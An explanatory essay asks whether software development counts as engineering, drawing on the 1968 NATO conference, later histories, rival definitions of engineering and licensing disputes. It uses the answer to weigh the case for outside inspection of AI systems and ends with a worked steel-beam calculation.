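# Whether Software Development Is Engineering, and What That Means for Inspecting AI Systems

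## Where the question comes from and what is being claimed

Software engineering is the usual name for specifying, writing, testing and maintaining computer programs, especially programs too large for one person. The name spread after a working conference that NATO's Science Committee sponsored in Garmisch, Germany, from 7 to 11 October 1968. People have argued ever since about whether making software is engineering in the sense that designing a bridge is. Some people now use the answer "no, or not yet" as a premise in arguing that outsiders ought to inspect AI systems.

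### Garmisch and Rome

More than fifty people from eleven countries attended the software engineering conference in Garmisch. Naur and Randell (1969) explain in *Software Engineering*, the conference report they edited, that a NATO study group chose the phrase "software engineering" to be provocative. It implied that software manufacture needed the "theoretical foundations and practical disciplines" that established branches of engineering already had. They also record general agreement that software engineering was still very rudimentary compared with those branches.

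Hollis Kinslow, a consultant who had worked on shared computer systems at IBM, made the complaint by comparing software to bridges. He said he had yet to see a bridge engineer attempt a record span, untried materials and an unfamiliar type of traffic all at once. He thought IBM had done the equivalent with OS/360 and TSS/360, two operating systems (the programs that manage a computer and share it among other programs). According to Edward David of Bell Labs, IBM's head, T. J. Watson, said that OS/360 had cost over $50 million a year during its preparation and taken at least 5,000 man-years.

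Kinslow was complaining about the size of the leap, and a bridge builder who took the same leap would also have gone beyond past experience. This reading fits a figure from David, who said that estimates for software tasks resembling earlier ones were in many cases accurate to within 10 to 30 percent. He thought nobody could even calculate the risk when a task contained new ideas. But his figure seems to concern the cost and duration of projects, and a team can forecast its budget well without knowing how its program will behave.

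Some participants at Garmisch were less gloomy than others. Kenneth Kolence disliked the word "crisis" and pointed out that sorting routines and payroll programs were not in one; the trouble was with large systems. John Buxton thought it obvious that 99 percent of computers worked tolerably well. Douglas Ross replied to Kolence that healthy arms and legs are no comfort during a heart attack.

A second conference met near Rome from 27 to 31 October 1969. In *Fifty Years of Software Engineering*, Randell (2018) recalls that everyone at Garmisch accepted that the term "software engineering" expressed "a need rather than a reality", while some participants in Rome talked as if the subject already existed. He adds that the organisers hoped to persuade NATO to fund an International Software Engineering Institute. Sceptical discussion ended the plan. Tom Simpson, an IBM employee, wrote a satire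 about the industrial production of masterpieces, in which L. da Vinci becomes project manager.

Randell left Rome so disillusioned that for years he would not use the term "software engineering", so his memory of the meeting calls for some care. But his view was not purely hindsight. In *Software Engineering Techniques*, the report of the meeting, Buxton and Randell (1970) wrote that the field had got its name "perhaps somewhat prematurely". The report doesn't independently confirm Randell's account, since he co-wrote it, but it was written within months of the meeting.

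Later writers made much more of Garmisch. In what became the standard account, a cross-section of the programming world met, discovered that it shared a "software crisis", and founded a discipline to cure it. In the draft paper *Dijkstra's Crisis*, the historian Haigh (2010) checked that account against the list of participants. He counted 24 people from universities, 10 from corporate research laboratories, 10 from other parts of computer manufacturers, and nobody from the banks, insurers and factories where most programmers worked. Of the 53 full participants, 28 had contributed to Algol, an international programming-language project that was then splitting into factions. The participants discussed OS/360 more than any other system, but as far as Haigh could find, none of them had worked on any part of it except the programming language PL/1. His findings are hard to reconcile with Buxton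 and Randell's claim that the complete spectrum of the field was at Garmisch, including people who directed really large projects.

The phrase "software crisis" has a similar history. Haigh found it only once in the 1968 report, in the editors' linking text. He credits its spread mainly to a 1972 prize lecture by Edsger Dijkstra, a Dutch computer scientist who regarded programming as a mathematical discipline. The report's dialogue also calls for some caution, because the editors assembled it from position papers and note-takers' summaries. Haigh repeats a story that Douglas McIlroy, a participant, called the result "a triumph of misapplied quotation".

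Haigh's companion draft, *Crisis, What Crisis?* (2010), traces how the legend grew in historians' work from 1988 onward. By 1996 a standard textbook was presenting Garmisch as the start of programming's change from a craft to a real engineering discipline. Haigh concedes that nothing in the broad outline of the usual account is "altogether false". The participants did worry and compare themselves unfavourably with other engineers.

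His correction matters here mainly because "software" in 1968 usually meant operating systems and compilers (programs that translate a programmer's code into machine instructions), and seldom the payroll and accounting programs that ordinary firms wrote for themselves. The agreement at Garmisch is therefore evidence about large systems of one kind, and much of it came from researchers who had not built the systems they criticized. The claim that software development in general falls short of engineering needs other evidence.

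### A footbridge and a payroll program

Suppose a town wants a footbridge over a stream and a firm wants a program to calculate its wages. Each needs a *specification*, a statement of what the thing must do, but not how. The bridge might need to span 12 metres, with a deck 2 metres wide that can carry a crowd pressing on every square metre with a force of 5 kilonewtons, equivalent to the weight of about 12 tonnes over the whole deck. The program might need to multiply each employee's hours by the hourly rate, and pay hours beyond 40 in a week at one and a half times that rate.

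*Design* is choosing how to meet the specification. The bridge designer chooses steel beams of a certain depth, and the program's designer chooses where to store the hours, in what order to do the sums and when to round to the nearest penny. *Construction* is building what was designed. For the bridge, people other than the designer usually cut, weld and lift the steel.

It is harder to say which part of making a program counts as construction. Copying a program takes almost no work, so the only candidate is writing the code. Peter Naur, one of the report's two editors, argued at Garmisch that writing code is not essentially different from design, because the people who do it still make decisions that affect how the system performs. He saw the boundary as a practical one, for dividing up the work. For example, a programmer who has to decide while coding which week a Sunday night shift belongs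 to is designing, even if the project plan lists the task as construction.

Before anyone cuts steel, a bridge designer calculates how far the beams will sag and how much they can carry. The calculation relies on a *predictive model*, a theory used to predict how something will behave before anyone builds or uses it. (Here, "model" never means an AI system.) Every predictive model has a *domain of validity*, the range of conditions in which it is known to hold. The simplest formula for a sagging beam holds as long as the steel would spring back once unloaded, but fails once the steel has bent permanently. Designers also leave a margin. If the beams can bear 240 kilonewtons and the expected load is 120, the *safety factor* is 2.

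A *design record* is the designer's drawings, calculations, assumptions and reasons, complete enough for another competent person to check the design from them. An *independent check* is when someone other than the designer checks the design from that record. *Inspection* is broader and covers any examination of a thing, its design record or its makers' process by someone other than the makers, against a stated standard. An official who compares the welds on the footbridge with a welding code is inspecting, and so is an outside accountant who runs last year's hours through the payroll program and compares the resulting wages with the rules on pay.

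An inspector or the makers might try to show two different things. *Verification* means showing that a system meets its specification. For example, if an employee whose rate is £20 an hour works 45 hours, and the specification pays 40 hours at £20 and 5 at £30, the correct pay is £950. A program that also gives £950 has passed one small test. *Validation* means showing that the specification describes what is actually needed.

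Suppose the firm's agreement with its staff actually grants overtime for anything beyond eight hours in a day. Someone who works three twelve-hour days has done 36 hours, and the program pays £720, as its specification requires. Under the agreement, 24 of those hours earn £20 an hour and the other 12 earn £30 an hour, which comes to £840. Comparing the program with its specification will not find the missing £120. The footbridge can go wrong in the same way. It may carry its crowd easily and still have steps at each end, because nobody thought of wheelchairs when specifying it.

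Ross told the conference that the deadliest idea in software was that people could specify what they were going to do and then do it. He thought most of the field's trouble came from this idea. The projects that people called successful had met their specifications, he said, but those specifications were "based upon the designers' ignorance before they started the job".

Outside inspection of software was already under discussion at Garmisch. In a working paper that Naur and Randell printed in full, A. I. Llewelyn and R. F. Wickens complained that customers had to buy software almost as an act of faith. They proposed that a large buyer, such as the British government, give each software product "type approval" before relying on it. Approval would have four stages: checking the manuals, confirming that a working copy existed, testing every promised facility in detail, and measuring speed and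 memory use. They estimated that approving a typical operating system, with its languages and standard applications, would take 75 man-months and 47 hours of machine time, and cost roughly £25,000. They suggested tying 10 percent of the price to each stage, so that a supplier would lose money by failing.

Llewelyn and Wickens saw two ways to find out whether a product meets its specification. The inspector can analyse the product in detail, or run experiments on it and look at the results. They expected to need experiments, partly because time was short and partly because inspectors often had limited access to detailed information about the product.

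Dijkstra said that testing was a very inefficient way to convince oneself that a program is correct. He did not believe that anyone could establish a product's quality after it was built, and thought the grounds for confidence had to come from the design work. Llewelyn answered that testing is one of the foundations of all science, and that it would be good if somebody published independent tests. Dijkstra wanted grounds for believing a program correct, while Llewelyn and Wickens wanted a buyer to know what he was getting and stated plainly that their procedure would not guarantee software free of errors.

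### The argument in five steps

The case for inspecting AI systems that starts from the comparison with bridges runs as follows.

1. Engineers in the established branches predict how a thing will behave from predictive models whose limits they know.
2. They record their design choices so that others can check them.
3. People who develop software often do neither.
4. People who make AI systems by training do so still less.
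5. Therefore people other than the makers should inspect AI systems.

In the fourth statement, training means that an optimisation procedure sets the numerical weights that produce the system's behaviour, instead of people writing instructions for it. The result is a *trained network*.

The first four statements are factual, and each could in principle be settled by evidence, though not the same kind. The first two describe what bridge designers and their colleagues do, so the relevant evidence is in their calculations, their drawings and the structures that fell down. These two statements also involve a choice, because they treat prediction and record-keeping as the habits that matter, while rival definitions of engineering emphasize others.

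The statement about software developers says "often", so it is a claim about frequency, and no single program can prove or refute it. It may also be true of large operating systems and false of payroll programs, much as Kolence said of the crisis. The statement about training makes two comparisons, one about prediction and one about record-keeping. A company might be unable to predict what its trained network will do and still keep excellent records of how it made the network.

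The fifth statement uses "therefore" to draw a conclusion about what should be done from four statements of fact. That conclusion needs a further premise, for instance that when the makers of a potentially harmful thing can neither predict its behaviour nor show their reasoning, somebody else ought to examine it. People can accept all four factual statements and reject this premise, perhaps because they would rather keep such systems out of dangerous uses, or because they trust courts to make careless companies pay damages. They can also accept the conclusion without accepting the factual statements, just as towns inspect footbridges even when the designers predicted and recorded everything properly.

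The inference also depends on an assumption about what inspectors can do. The person who checks the footbridge's design works from a design record and a predictive model with known limits. According to the fourth statement, the makers of trained networks have less of both to give an inspector. If that is right, the facts that make people want an inspector also leave the inspector with less to work from. Inspection of AI systems could then be necessary, insufficient, or both.

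## What makes an activity engineering

Prediction and record-keeping are only two of the habits people have used to define engineering. Some writers define it by how engineers make decisions, and others by what engineers owe the public. One writer instead asked people who had worked as engineers. The choice of definition matters because a job can count as engineering under one and not another.

Four jobs will serve as test cases. Roman builders put up stone arches, some of which people still cross. Chemical engineers design and run the processes that make products like toothpaste and clean water in bulk. Flight-control programmers write the software that moves an aircraft's control surfaces. A web developer builds the website where a small shop sells candles.

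### From craft to codified knowledge

Mary Shaw, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University, examined older engineering fields in *Prospects for an engineering discipline of software* (1990) and concluded that software was not yet a true engineering discipline but could become one. The slides of her later lecture *Progress toward an Engineering Discipline of Software* define engineering as creating cost-effective solutions to practical problems by applying codified knowledge to building things, in the service of mankind. Codified knowledge is knowledge written down so that others can learn and apply it. Shaw first wrote "scientific" but replaced it with "codified", which also covers rules that worked before anyone could explain them, such as a fifteenth-century rule that a bridge's piers should be a quarter as thick as the bridge was high.

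Shaw lists four marks of engineering:

1. Limited time, knowledge and resources force engineers to make trade-offs.
2. The best-codified knowledge available, preferably science, shapes their designs.
3. Reference materials make knowledge and past experience available to them.
4. Analysis of a design predicts the properties of the finished thing.

In her account, a field acquires these marks in stages. Craft workers learn by trying things and repairing what fails. When people start producing for a market, they need procedures and rules of thumb that they can teach. Commercial practice then raises problems that these rules don't solve, which prompts scientific work. The field becomes engineering once the science can guide design. She writes that engineering "enables ordinary people to do things that formerly required virtuosos". The process is slow, and she cites a 1985 estimate that a new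 software technique takes 15 to 20 years to get from basic research to general use.

Shaw puts Roman bridge builders at the craft stage. They did not deliberately use mathematics to determine the size or shape of a bridge, though their construction methods lasted until the nineteenth century. They had some reference material, such as the architect Vitruvius's treatise on building from about 25 BC, and they must have made trade-offs, but they lacked predictive analysis. An arch that has stood for two thousand years had enough safety margin, but its builders could not have said how much, and we cannot count the arches that fell because they are gone.

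Chemical engineering counts as engineering because its practitioners predict how a plant will behave and then correct it. They calculate how much material and heat will enter and leave each vessel before anyone builds the plant, and they adjust the process once it is running.

Flight-control programmers partly pass this test. Shaw pairs programs that keep adjusting something to reach a target with control theory, the mathematics of feedback. Engineers can use control theory to work out before a flight whether an autopilot will settle at the height the pilot asked for or swing above and below it. But the calculation assumes that the code does what the equations require and that the program's model of the world is accurate. Kang and Shaw (2024), in *tl;dr*, recall a Lufthansa airliner that overran a runway in 1993, killing two people and injuring 56. Its software treated wheels turning above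 a certain speed as a sign that the aircraft was on the ground, but the wheels aquaplaned on the wet runway and did not turn fast enough.

The maker of the candle shop's website probably starts from a ready-made framework. Shaw counts frameworks among the modern ways of passing on design knowledge, so this person uses codified knowledge, perhaps without having read any. Similarly, Pennsylvania's transport department requires designers of simple bridges to use its program, BRADD. BRADD covers spans of 18 to 200 feet, so a designer who needs a 250-foot span knows that it doesn't apply. The website's maker seldom has a comparable figure for how many customers can order at once before some orders are lost.

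Shaw's verdict on software has changed. Kang and Shaw call software engineering a rich and robust discipline, in a paper that defends the field against predictions that AI will make it obsolete. Their argument rests partly on separating jobs that share a title. "Programmers" mainly write code towards goals set by someone else, "engineers" are responsible for a system's design and quality, and "vernacular developers" write software for their own purposes without much training in computing. They also concede that the reasons for design decisions are often unrecorded and lost when the people who know them leave. Shaw was less confident in her earlier slides. She thought handbooks came out too slowly to help software designers, standards were relatively weak and guidance on trade-offs was largely missing. When she asked whether software was engineering yet, she listed a software update that destroyed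 an X-ray satellite and a bank's failure to process 275,000 salary payments.

She also wanted the cost of assurance to rise with the consequences of failure, and thought the most critical applications needed engineering most. On that view, it's acceptable that nobody analyses the candle shop's website in advance.

### Working without certainty

Billy Vaughn Koen, an American engineer, thought that standards like Shaw's misjudged the role of science in engineering. In *Definition of the Engineering Method* (1985), he described engineering as a strategy for making the best possible change in a poorly understood situation with the resources available. The strategy is to use *heuristics*, rules that help solve a problem but sometimes fail. A safety factor is a heuristic, and Koen thought a scientific formula is one too when an engineer relies on it.

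All four test cases meet Koen's definition, including the Romans, since he held that the method is as old as humanity. A cook who stretches the soup for unexpected guests meets it too. The definition is too wide to explain Kinslow's complaint at Garmisch, where he compared OS/360 to a reckless bridge. But Koen also says that engineers should be judged by the best practice of their time, not by how things turned out. That standard helps anyone who has to decide whether a failed design was also careless.

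The blogger jerf, in *Programming Is Real Engineering, And AI Proves It* (2026), also argues that programming's method makes it engineering. He says hotel builders plan so carefully because they have no alternative. If they could put up a hotel for $2.82, walk through it, decide they wanted a pool and build it again for $3.17, they would. Programmers can work this way, and they have added automated tests, reviews of one another's code and systems that keep every earlier version. His evidence is the success of AI coding agents, which fail these checks and try again until they get a good result.

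This is decent evidence that programmers have a disciplined way of finding mistakes. It doesn't show whether they can predict if a program will work, because the agent finds that out by building the program and running the checks. The method also becomes expensive when failed attempts are expensive. A flight-control programmer can rebuild the program for very little money, but rebuilding the aircraft would cost far more.

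In *What Engineers Know and How They Know It* (1990), Walter Vincenti, an aeronautical engineer who became a historian of technology, distinguished normal design from radical design. In *normal design*, the engineer knows from the start how the device works and how its parts are usually arranged. Before the jet, for example, designers of aircraft engines assumed that the engine would have pistons and burn petrol. In *radical design*, the arrangement, or even the working principle, is largely unknown, as it was for the first people to design a turbojet. Kang and Shaw similarly divide software work into routine and innovative design, and note that real projects usually mix the two.

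Normal and radical design are both engineering, so the distinction doesn't settle who is an engineer. But it helps explain how people can be reliable without a predictive model. Roman builders repeated a form with a long history, and the candle shop's website has the same catalogue, basket and checkout as thousands of others. The designers of the first airliners with computers between the pilot and the control surfaces had much less experience to draw on. In these terms, Kinslow was complaining that IBM had treated a radical design as a normal one.

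### What engineers owe the public

Ian Bogost, a media scholar then at the Georgia Institute of Technology, bases his argument on duty. In *Programmers*, an article for *The Atlantic*, Bogost (2015) tells programmers to stop calling themselves engineers. He accuses technology companies of "engineerwashing", or borrowing the reputation for care that older branches of engineering earned through long training and regulation. He concedes that many working engineers have no licence. He also counts some software projects as engineering, such as self-driving cars, which have to deal with roads, pedestrians and vehicle standards. He thinks spreadsheets and airline reservation systems were once something like bridges, because correcting them after release was expensive.

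Bogost's test is about consequences and contact with the world outside the computer. Flight-control programmers pass it easily. The maker of the candle shop's website seems to fail, but a website that takes card payments carries a small version of the risk behind the Target and Home Depot data breaches, which Bogost gives as examples of dangerous failure. The blogger Dr. Drang (2015), in *Software and engineering*, accepted Bogost's conclusion that programmers mostly aren't engineers but not his reasons, and complained that Bogost concentrated on having a disciplined process.

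The philosopher Michael Davis defines engineering by the people who do it rather than by what they make. He defines a profession as people in the same occupation who organise voluntarily to earn a living by openly serving a moral ideal, beyond what law, the market, ordinary morality and public opinion would demand. Engineers belong to one such profession, with its own training and codes of ethics. On this view, a chemical engineer who takes a job building the candle shop's website may still be an engineer, but that doesn't make the website any more of an engineered product. A Roman builder can't have been an engineer, because the profession didn't exist. Whether flight-control programmers are engineers depends on their training and the standards they have committed themselves to.

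David Parnas, a computer scientist who is also a licensed engineer in Canada, wants institutions to enforce the commitment. In a 2011 book chapter that Randell quotes, he proposed calling software engineers "Paid Software Developers", because they are paid to develop software but hold no credentials relevant to developing it. In *Software Engineering: A Profession in Waiting*, Parnas (2021) says software engineering lacks three things that a profession has: an authority that licenses competent people and disciplines bad practice, a body that accredits the courses they take, and "demand-side legislation", meaning laws that reserve certain work for licence holders. He argues that clients can't tell who is competent. He also expects employers to resist licensing, because a licensed engineer is supposed to put public safety before the employer's profit.

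Flight-control programmers fail this standard along with the maker of the candle shop's website, although the programmers' work is far more exacting. Roman builders fail it too. Vitruvius wished that Rome had a law like an old one at Ephesus, which made an architect pledge his property when he gave the estimate for a public building. If the cost ran more than a quarter over the estimate, the city took the excess from him.

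### Licensing software engineers

In the United States, a Professional Engineer is someone a state has authorised to use that title and offer engineering services to the public. Candidates usually earn an accredited degree, pass an eight-hour examination on the fundamentals of engineering, gain four years of experience and pass a second examination on practice. In June 1998 the Texas licensing board voted to recognise software engineering as a branch of engineering and asked two computing societies to help define the examinations.

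One of them, the Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), refused to support the plan. Its council declared in May 1999 that licensing was premature, and in June 2000 it withdrew from a joint committee that it thought had become too closely tied to licensing. The council argued that people would read a licence as an assurance that its holder could consistently produce reliable software, and that the field knew too little to give that assurance. This objection relates more to Shaw's marks than to public duty.

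An ACM task force on safety-critical software also unanimously rejected licensing. Its chairs, John Knight and Nancy Leveson, gave the reasons in *Should Software Engineers Be Licensed?* (2002), and some were practical. The fundamentals examination covered chemistry, fluid mechanics and thermodynamics, and studying these would leave students little time for software. The examiners had also switched to multiple-choice questions after legal challenges to subjective marking, and Knight and Leveson doubted that such questions could test anyone's skill in writing safety-critical software.

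Their most damaging objection was that most American engineers have no licence, so a licence can't be what makes someone an engineer. In 2001 about 40 percent of American civil engineers and about 10 percent of electrical engineers were licensed. Nearly all states exempt engineers who work for a company, so virtually everyone who writes safety-critical software would need no licence. Under this exemption, neither a chemical engineer at a toothpaste factory nor a flight-control programmer at an aircraft company needs one. Where a state does require a licence, as for roads and buildings, only the person who authorises the design for submission has to hold it, however many others worked on the design.

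The National Society of Professional Engineers (NSPE) developed a licensing examination for software engineers with the Texas board and two bodies linked to the IEEE, an institute for electrical and electronics engineers, according to NSPE's *NCEES Ends Software Engineering PE Exam* (2018). NCEES, the council that runs licensing examinations for the states, first offered it in 2013. After five sittings it had had only 81 candidates, and 19 people registered for April 2018. The council dropped it after April 2019. Aaron Collins, an engineering dean who sat on IEEE-USA's licensing committee, partly blames the fundamentals examination, which candidates had to pass first and for which many competent software engineers lacked the background. Those who can pass the fundamentals examination may still take the computer engineering examination, which covers software inside devices.

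Hardly any software job required the licence, so few people had a reason to sit the examination. The total of eighty-one candidates, though tiny for such a large occupation, is therefore weak evidence of whether software is engineering. Parnas likewise says that without demand-side legislation, progress on licensing is almost inconsequential.

In Canada, the dispute was over the title "software engineer". The Association of Professional Engineers and Geoscientists of Alberta (APEGA), the province's regulator, asked a court to stop Getty Images and Jobber from using it. The court refused on 9 November 2023. Mondaq's *Software engineer an industry norm or a professional designation* reports the court's finding that technology employees who use the title are not practising engineering. Three days before the ruling, the provincial government had introduced a bill to exempt the title. Engineers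 Canada's *Alberta government proposes expansion to software engineer title* notes that the bill kept "professional engineer" for registered people. The bill took effect on 7 December, according to Mondaq's *Eye on regulation*. The next day APEGA appealed the court's decision, arguing that public trust in engineering is built around the title (APEGA, 2023). APEGA (2024) reported that the Court of Appeal found the appeal moot.

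The exemption covers only the job title. APEGA stressed that anyone who practises engineering in the technology industry still needs a licence, whatever their job is called. It also blamed the change on lobbying by companies that wanted to use the title for recruiting. Albertans can now call themselves software engineers even if their work isn't legally engineering. That may be a sensible compromise, but it leaves open which software work is risky enough to need a licensed person.

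Britain, by contrast, has given security specialists a recognised place in the engineering profession. Professional Security's *Engineer registration* reports that the Engineering Council has licensed the Chartered Institute of Information Security to assess members for registration as Chartered Engineers. The institute is the first body dedicated to cyber security to hold such a licence. Registration doesn't reserve any work for these specialists, so in Parnas's terms Britain has added certification without the demand-side legislation.

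### Asking people who have done both jobs

Hillel Wayne, a programmer and essayist, noticed that most people arguing about whether software development is engineering had never worked as engineers in an older branch. For *Are We Really Engineers?*, he interviewed 17 people who had worked professionally in both fields for at least a year each, whom he calls crossovers. They had spent between a year and a half and more than 15 years in the older branches, including civil, mechanical, electrical, chemical and industrial engineering. Each interview lasted between half an hour and two hours, and he recorded 24 hours in total. Partway through the project, he began asking the crossovers whether they considered software engineering to be engineering, and 15 of the 17 said yes.

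The way this group was selected probably pushes the count towards yes, though nobody can say by how much. All 17 had moved from an older branch into software, and Wayne could find nobody who had gone the other way. Engineers who tried software, thought it slapdash and went back would probably have answered no. In the notes to a talk on the project, *Is Software Engineering Real Engineering?*, he adds that most of those he asked strongly preferred their software jobs, and people tend to think well of work they have chosen. Most lived in the United States or Britain, and none came from aerospace or nuclear engineering, where one might expect the strictest standards.

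Many of them also thought that although software engineering is real engineering, a lot of people who write software aren't doing it, just as most people who work with electricity aren't electrical engineers. So the 15 votes don't show that the candle shop example is engineering.

The interviews are better evidence about engineers' daily work, because the crossovers were describing what they had seen. Wayne's *We Are Not Special* describes a man who measured vibration on oil rigs because the finished rigs often differed from their designs. Circuit boards commonly failed the first time and went back to the factory for another two weeks. A former chemical engineer used to start the day by checking what had gone wrong overnight. When Wayne asked whether software was more unpredictable than their old work, several of the crossovers laughed. Some thought software teams kept better records, having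 seen critical information neglected in spreadsheets and filing cabinets. People who compare software with a bridge that behaves exactly as calculated overestimate how common such predictability is in engineering.

But Wayne's best example also shows that an engineer's prediction includes a margin of error. A resistor, the part that limits current in a circuit, may carry coloured bands for 5,600 ohms and a gold band for a tolerance of 5 percent, so its real value lies between 5,320 and 5,880 ohms. Wayne reasonably concludes that software is more consistent, since nobody expects a sorting program to sort correctly only 95 percent of the time. However, the designer knows from the gold band how wrong the prediction can be, and most programs come with no such information.

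Wayne ends up defining engineering by *family resemblance*, an idea from the philosopher Ludwig Wittgenstein. Members of a family can look alike without all sharing any one feature, and Wayne thinks the branches of engineering are related in the same way. He points out that chemical engineering looks little like civil engineering and relies heavily on experiment, yet nobody disputes that it is engineering. He suspects that people would refuse to call it engineering if it were starting now.

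He then says that something becomes engineering if enough engineers say it is, which is a different test from resemblance. An outsider can check resemblance feature by feature, but this second test requires already knowing who counts as an engineer, which was the original question.

| | Prediction from codified knowledge (Shaw) | Heuristics under uncertainty (Koen) | Licensed profession (Parnas) | Family resemblance (Wayne) |
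|---|---|---|---|---|
| Roman arch builders | No | Yes | No | Probably |
| Chemical engineers | Yes | Yes | Some | Yes |
| Flight-control programmers | In part | Yes | Rarely | Yes |
| Maker of a shop's website | Rarely | Yes | No | Disputed |

Koen and Shaw judge the Romans differently because Koen looks at what builders do when they are unsure, while Shaw looks at what they can work out in advance. Flight-control programmers do worst on licensing, which depends on local law and on who employs them. They could gain or lose the title by moving to another country, even if their work stayed the same. The website's maker does better under Wayne's test than one might expect. Wayne agrees that most people don't see a website as engineered, but he thinks that its maker could learn to do software engineering without much retraining, and that an electrician would need far more to become an electrical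 engineer.

### The engineer's stamp

Pete Warden, a software engineer who once worked at Apple, is more concerned with who is held responsible for failures than with the word "engineering". *Why the software industry needs a lot of regulation* (2026) begins with the physical stamp that structural engineers put on plans they approve. If a building falls down because of its design, the engineer who stamped the plans is personally responsible. Warden says people who write software can release code that kills hundreds with nothing close to that accountability. American law partly supports his claim. When Knight and Leveson wrote, courts consistently refused to let people sue software engineers for malpractice. Malpractice means falling short of the standards of one's profession, and the courts reasoned that software engineering was not a licensed profession.

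Wayne had already answered this kind of argument. Licences are "a political and social construct", he writes, and not part of what engineering is. In 1906, no American state required one. Wyoming was the first to require one, because its irrigation projects kept going over budget and legislators hoped that accredited engineers would give better estimates. Wayne grants that licensing spread because unregulated work killed people.

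Wayne and Warden disagree less than they seem to. Wayne asks what engineering is, while Warden asks what the public should demand. Wayne says he has some sympathy with the view that working unlicensed is immoral, and Warden does not believe in licensing everyone who writes software. Warden estimates that America has two million software engineers, many of them self-taught, and 200,000 civil engineers. Wayne can be right that licences are a social construct without weakening Warden's case, because social constructs such as speed limits can still be worth having.

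Warden's example raises a harder problem for him. The St Francis Dam, north of Los Angeles, failed in March 1928 and killed around 400 people, and California began requiring civil engineers to hold licences as a result. But the dam already had someone to answer for it. William Mulholland, the city's self-taught chief water engineer, had overseen its design and inspected it hours before it failed, and he took the blame at the inquest. The coroner's jury concluded that no great dam should depend on one man's judgement, however eminent he was, without a check by independent experts. A licensing requirement might have kept out a less able engineer than Mulholland, but it would not by itself have made anyone else check his design.

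Warden's proposals come closer to that than his stamp does. He wants every software project to have a single owner, usually the technical lead, who can veto decisions that affect safety. He admits that executives could dismiss an owner who used the veto. In that case, he suggests, the owner should object in writing, citing a recognised code of ethics, so that anyone who later sues the company has better evidence. He also proposes anonymous reporting of software incidents, modelled on NASA's system for aviation.

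Knight and Leveson feared that if people could sue software engineers for malpractice, juries and insurers would gradually decide what counted as good practice, and might get it wrong. Professional standards would need to be very clear before such lawsuits were allowed. Malpractice suits therefore also depend on codified knowledge, because a court can hardly say that a designer fell below the field's standard if the field doesn't have one.

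### What an inspector can use

An inspector who visited the town that wants the footbridge and the firm with the payroll program would need something to check, something to check it against, and someone who has to act on the result. It wouldn't help to know that both designers relied on heuristics, since everyone does, or help much to know that a panel of former engineers would recognise one of them as a colleague.

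Prediction, which Shaw treats as a mark of engineering, gives the inspector something to check against. If the designer has calculated that the deck will sag 20 millimetres under a full crowd, the inspector can load the deck and measure. The limits of the predictive model matter as much as the predicted sag, because beyond them a good measurement today doesn't show how the deck will behave later. Without a predictive model, the inspector can still run experiments, as Llewelyn and Wickens proposed for software in 1968, but has less reason to trust that the system will work in untested cases.

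The inspector can check the design record. The American licensing system relies on one, since a state that requires a licence also requires someone to submit the design documents for approval, and the stamp goes on the plans. Warden recognises that this is hard to copy in software, because a skyscraper's design is largely settled before building starts, while a program's design keeps changing after release. A stamp on one version of a program therefore gives little assurance about later versions.

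The inspector also needs someone with the authority to fix what the inspection finds or to stop the work. A licence is one way to give a person that authority, and Warden's owner with a veto is another. A company can pay damages, but somebody inside it still has to read the findings and have a reason to act on them. St Francis suggests that this person can't replace the independent check. Knight and Leveson listed independent inspection of software among the alternatives to licensing the people who write it.

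None of this requires the inspector to decide whether programmers are engineers. If the payroll program underpays someone by £120, the wages are wrong regardless of the programmer's job title.

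## How a bridge is predicted before it is built

A steel beam under a small road bridge might span 10 metres and rest freely on a support at each end, an arrangement engineers call *simply supported*. Each metre of the beam might carry 20 kilonewtons (kN), including its own weight. That load is about the weight of a two-tonne car. Before anyone orders the steel, a designer can work out with a short hand calculation whether the beam is strong enough.

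### The beam calculation

The total load is 200 kN, so each support pushes up with 100 kN. The load bends the beam most in the middle. Engineers measure this bending with the *bending moment*, a force multiplied by the distance at which it acts. To find it, the designer imagines cutting the beam at its midpoint and considers only the left half. The support pushes up with 100 kN at 5 metres from the cut, which produces a moment of 500 kilonewton-metres (kNm). The load on that half pushes down with 100 kN at an average of 2.5 metres from the cut, which subtracts 250 kNm. The steel at the midpoint has to resist the remaining 250 kNm. The general formula is wL²/8, where w is the load per metre and L is the span.

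Bending squeezes the top of the beam and stretches the bottom. The force on each unit of area inside the steel is the *stress*, and it is highest at the top and bottom surfaces. The stress there depends on the size and shape of the beam's cross-section, which engineers summarise in a number called the *section modulus*. For a solid rectangle, this is the width times the square of the depth, divided by six. Because the depth is squared, a plank resists bending much better on its edge than lying flat. If the steel beam has a section modulus of 1,500 cubic centimetres, dividing the bending moment by it gives a stress of about 167 megapascals (MPa), or 167 newtons per square millimetre.

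The *yield strength* of steel is the stress at which it starts to bend permanently. For a common structural steel it is 355 MPa, and 355 divided by 167 gives a safety factor of about 2.1. Since the stress rises in proportion to the load, the beam could carry nearly 43 kN per metre before its surface began to yield.

The safety margin covers things the designer knows only roughly, such as how heavy the traffic will be and how much steel varies from batch to batch. Modern design codes usually split it in two, raising the expected load by one factor and lowering the assumed strength by another. Either way, the margin only allows for error in what the designer has considered, and it may not help against a kind of failure that is missing from the calculation.

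The designer can also predict how far the beam will sag, which is easier to measure than stress. If the beam is 450 millimetres deep, the formula for sag gives a drop of about 37 millimetres at the midpoint under the full load.

### What the designer can conclude

With the same formula, the designer can calculate the effect of a change before making it.

| Change to the beam | Bending moment (kNm) | Calculated stress (MPa) | Safety factor |
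|---|---|---|---|
| None | 250 | 167 | 2.13 |
| Load 1 percent heavier | 252.5 | 168 | 2.11 |
| Load 10 percent heavier | 275 | 183 | 1.94 |
| Span of 11 metres | 302.5 | 202 | 1.76 |
| Span of 20 metres | 1,000 | 667 | 0.53 |

The 20-metre beam is too weak, and its calculated stress of 667 MPa is fictional, because the steel would yield long before reaching it.

Short of that point, small changes have small effects. A slight error in the load causes a slight error in the calculated stress, and a beam made slightly too thin is only slightly weaker. This continuity also makes tests informative. If the beam carries 30 kN per metre and springs back, it can carry any lighter load spread in the same way, so engineers don't have to test each one.

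The lighter load must be of the same kind. For a single weight at the midpoint, the bending moment is the weight times the span, divided by four. Ignoring the beam's own weight, a 150 kN machine at the midpoint would cause a bending moment of 375 kNm, 50% more than 200 kN spread evenly. A successful test with the heavier load would therefore not show that the beam could safely carry the machine. Carrying a load once also doesn't show that the beam can carry it ten million times, because repeated loading can cause *fatigue*, the cracking of metal at stresses well below its yield strength.

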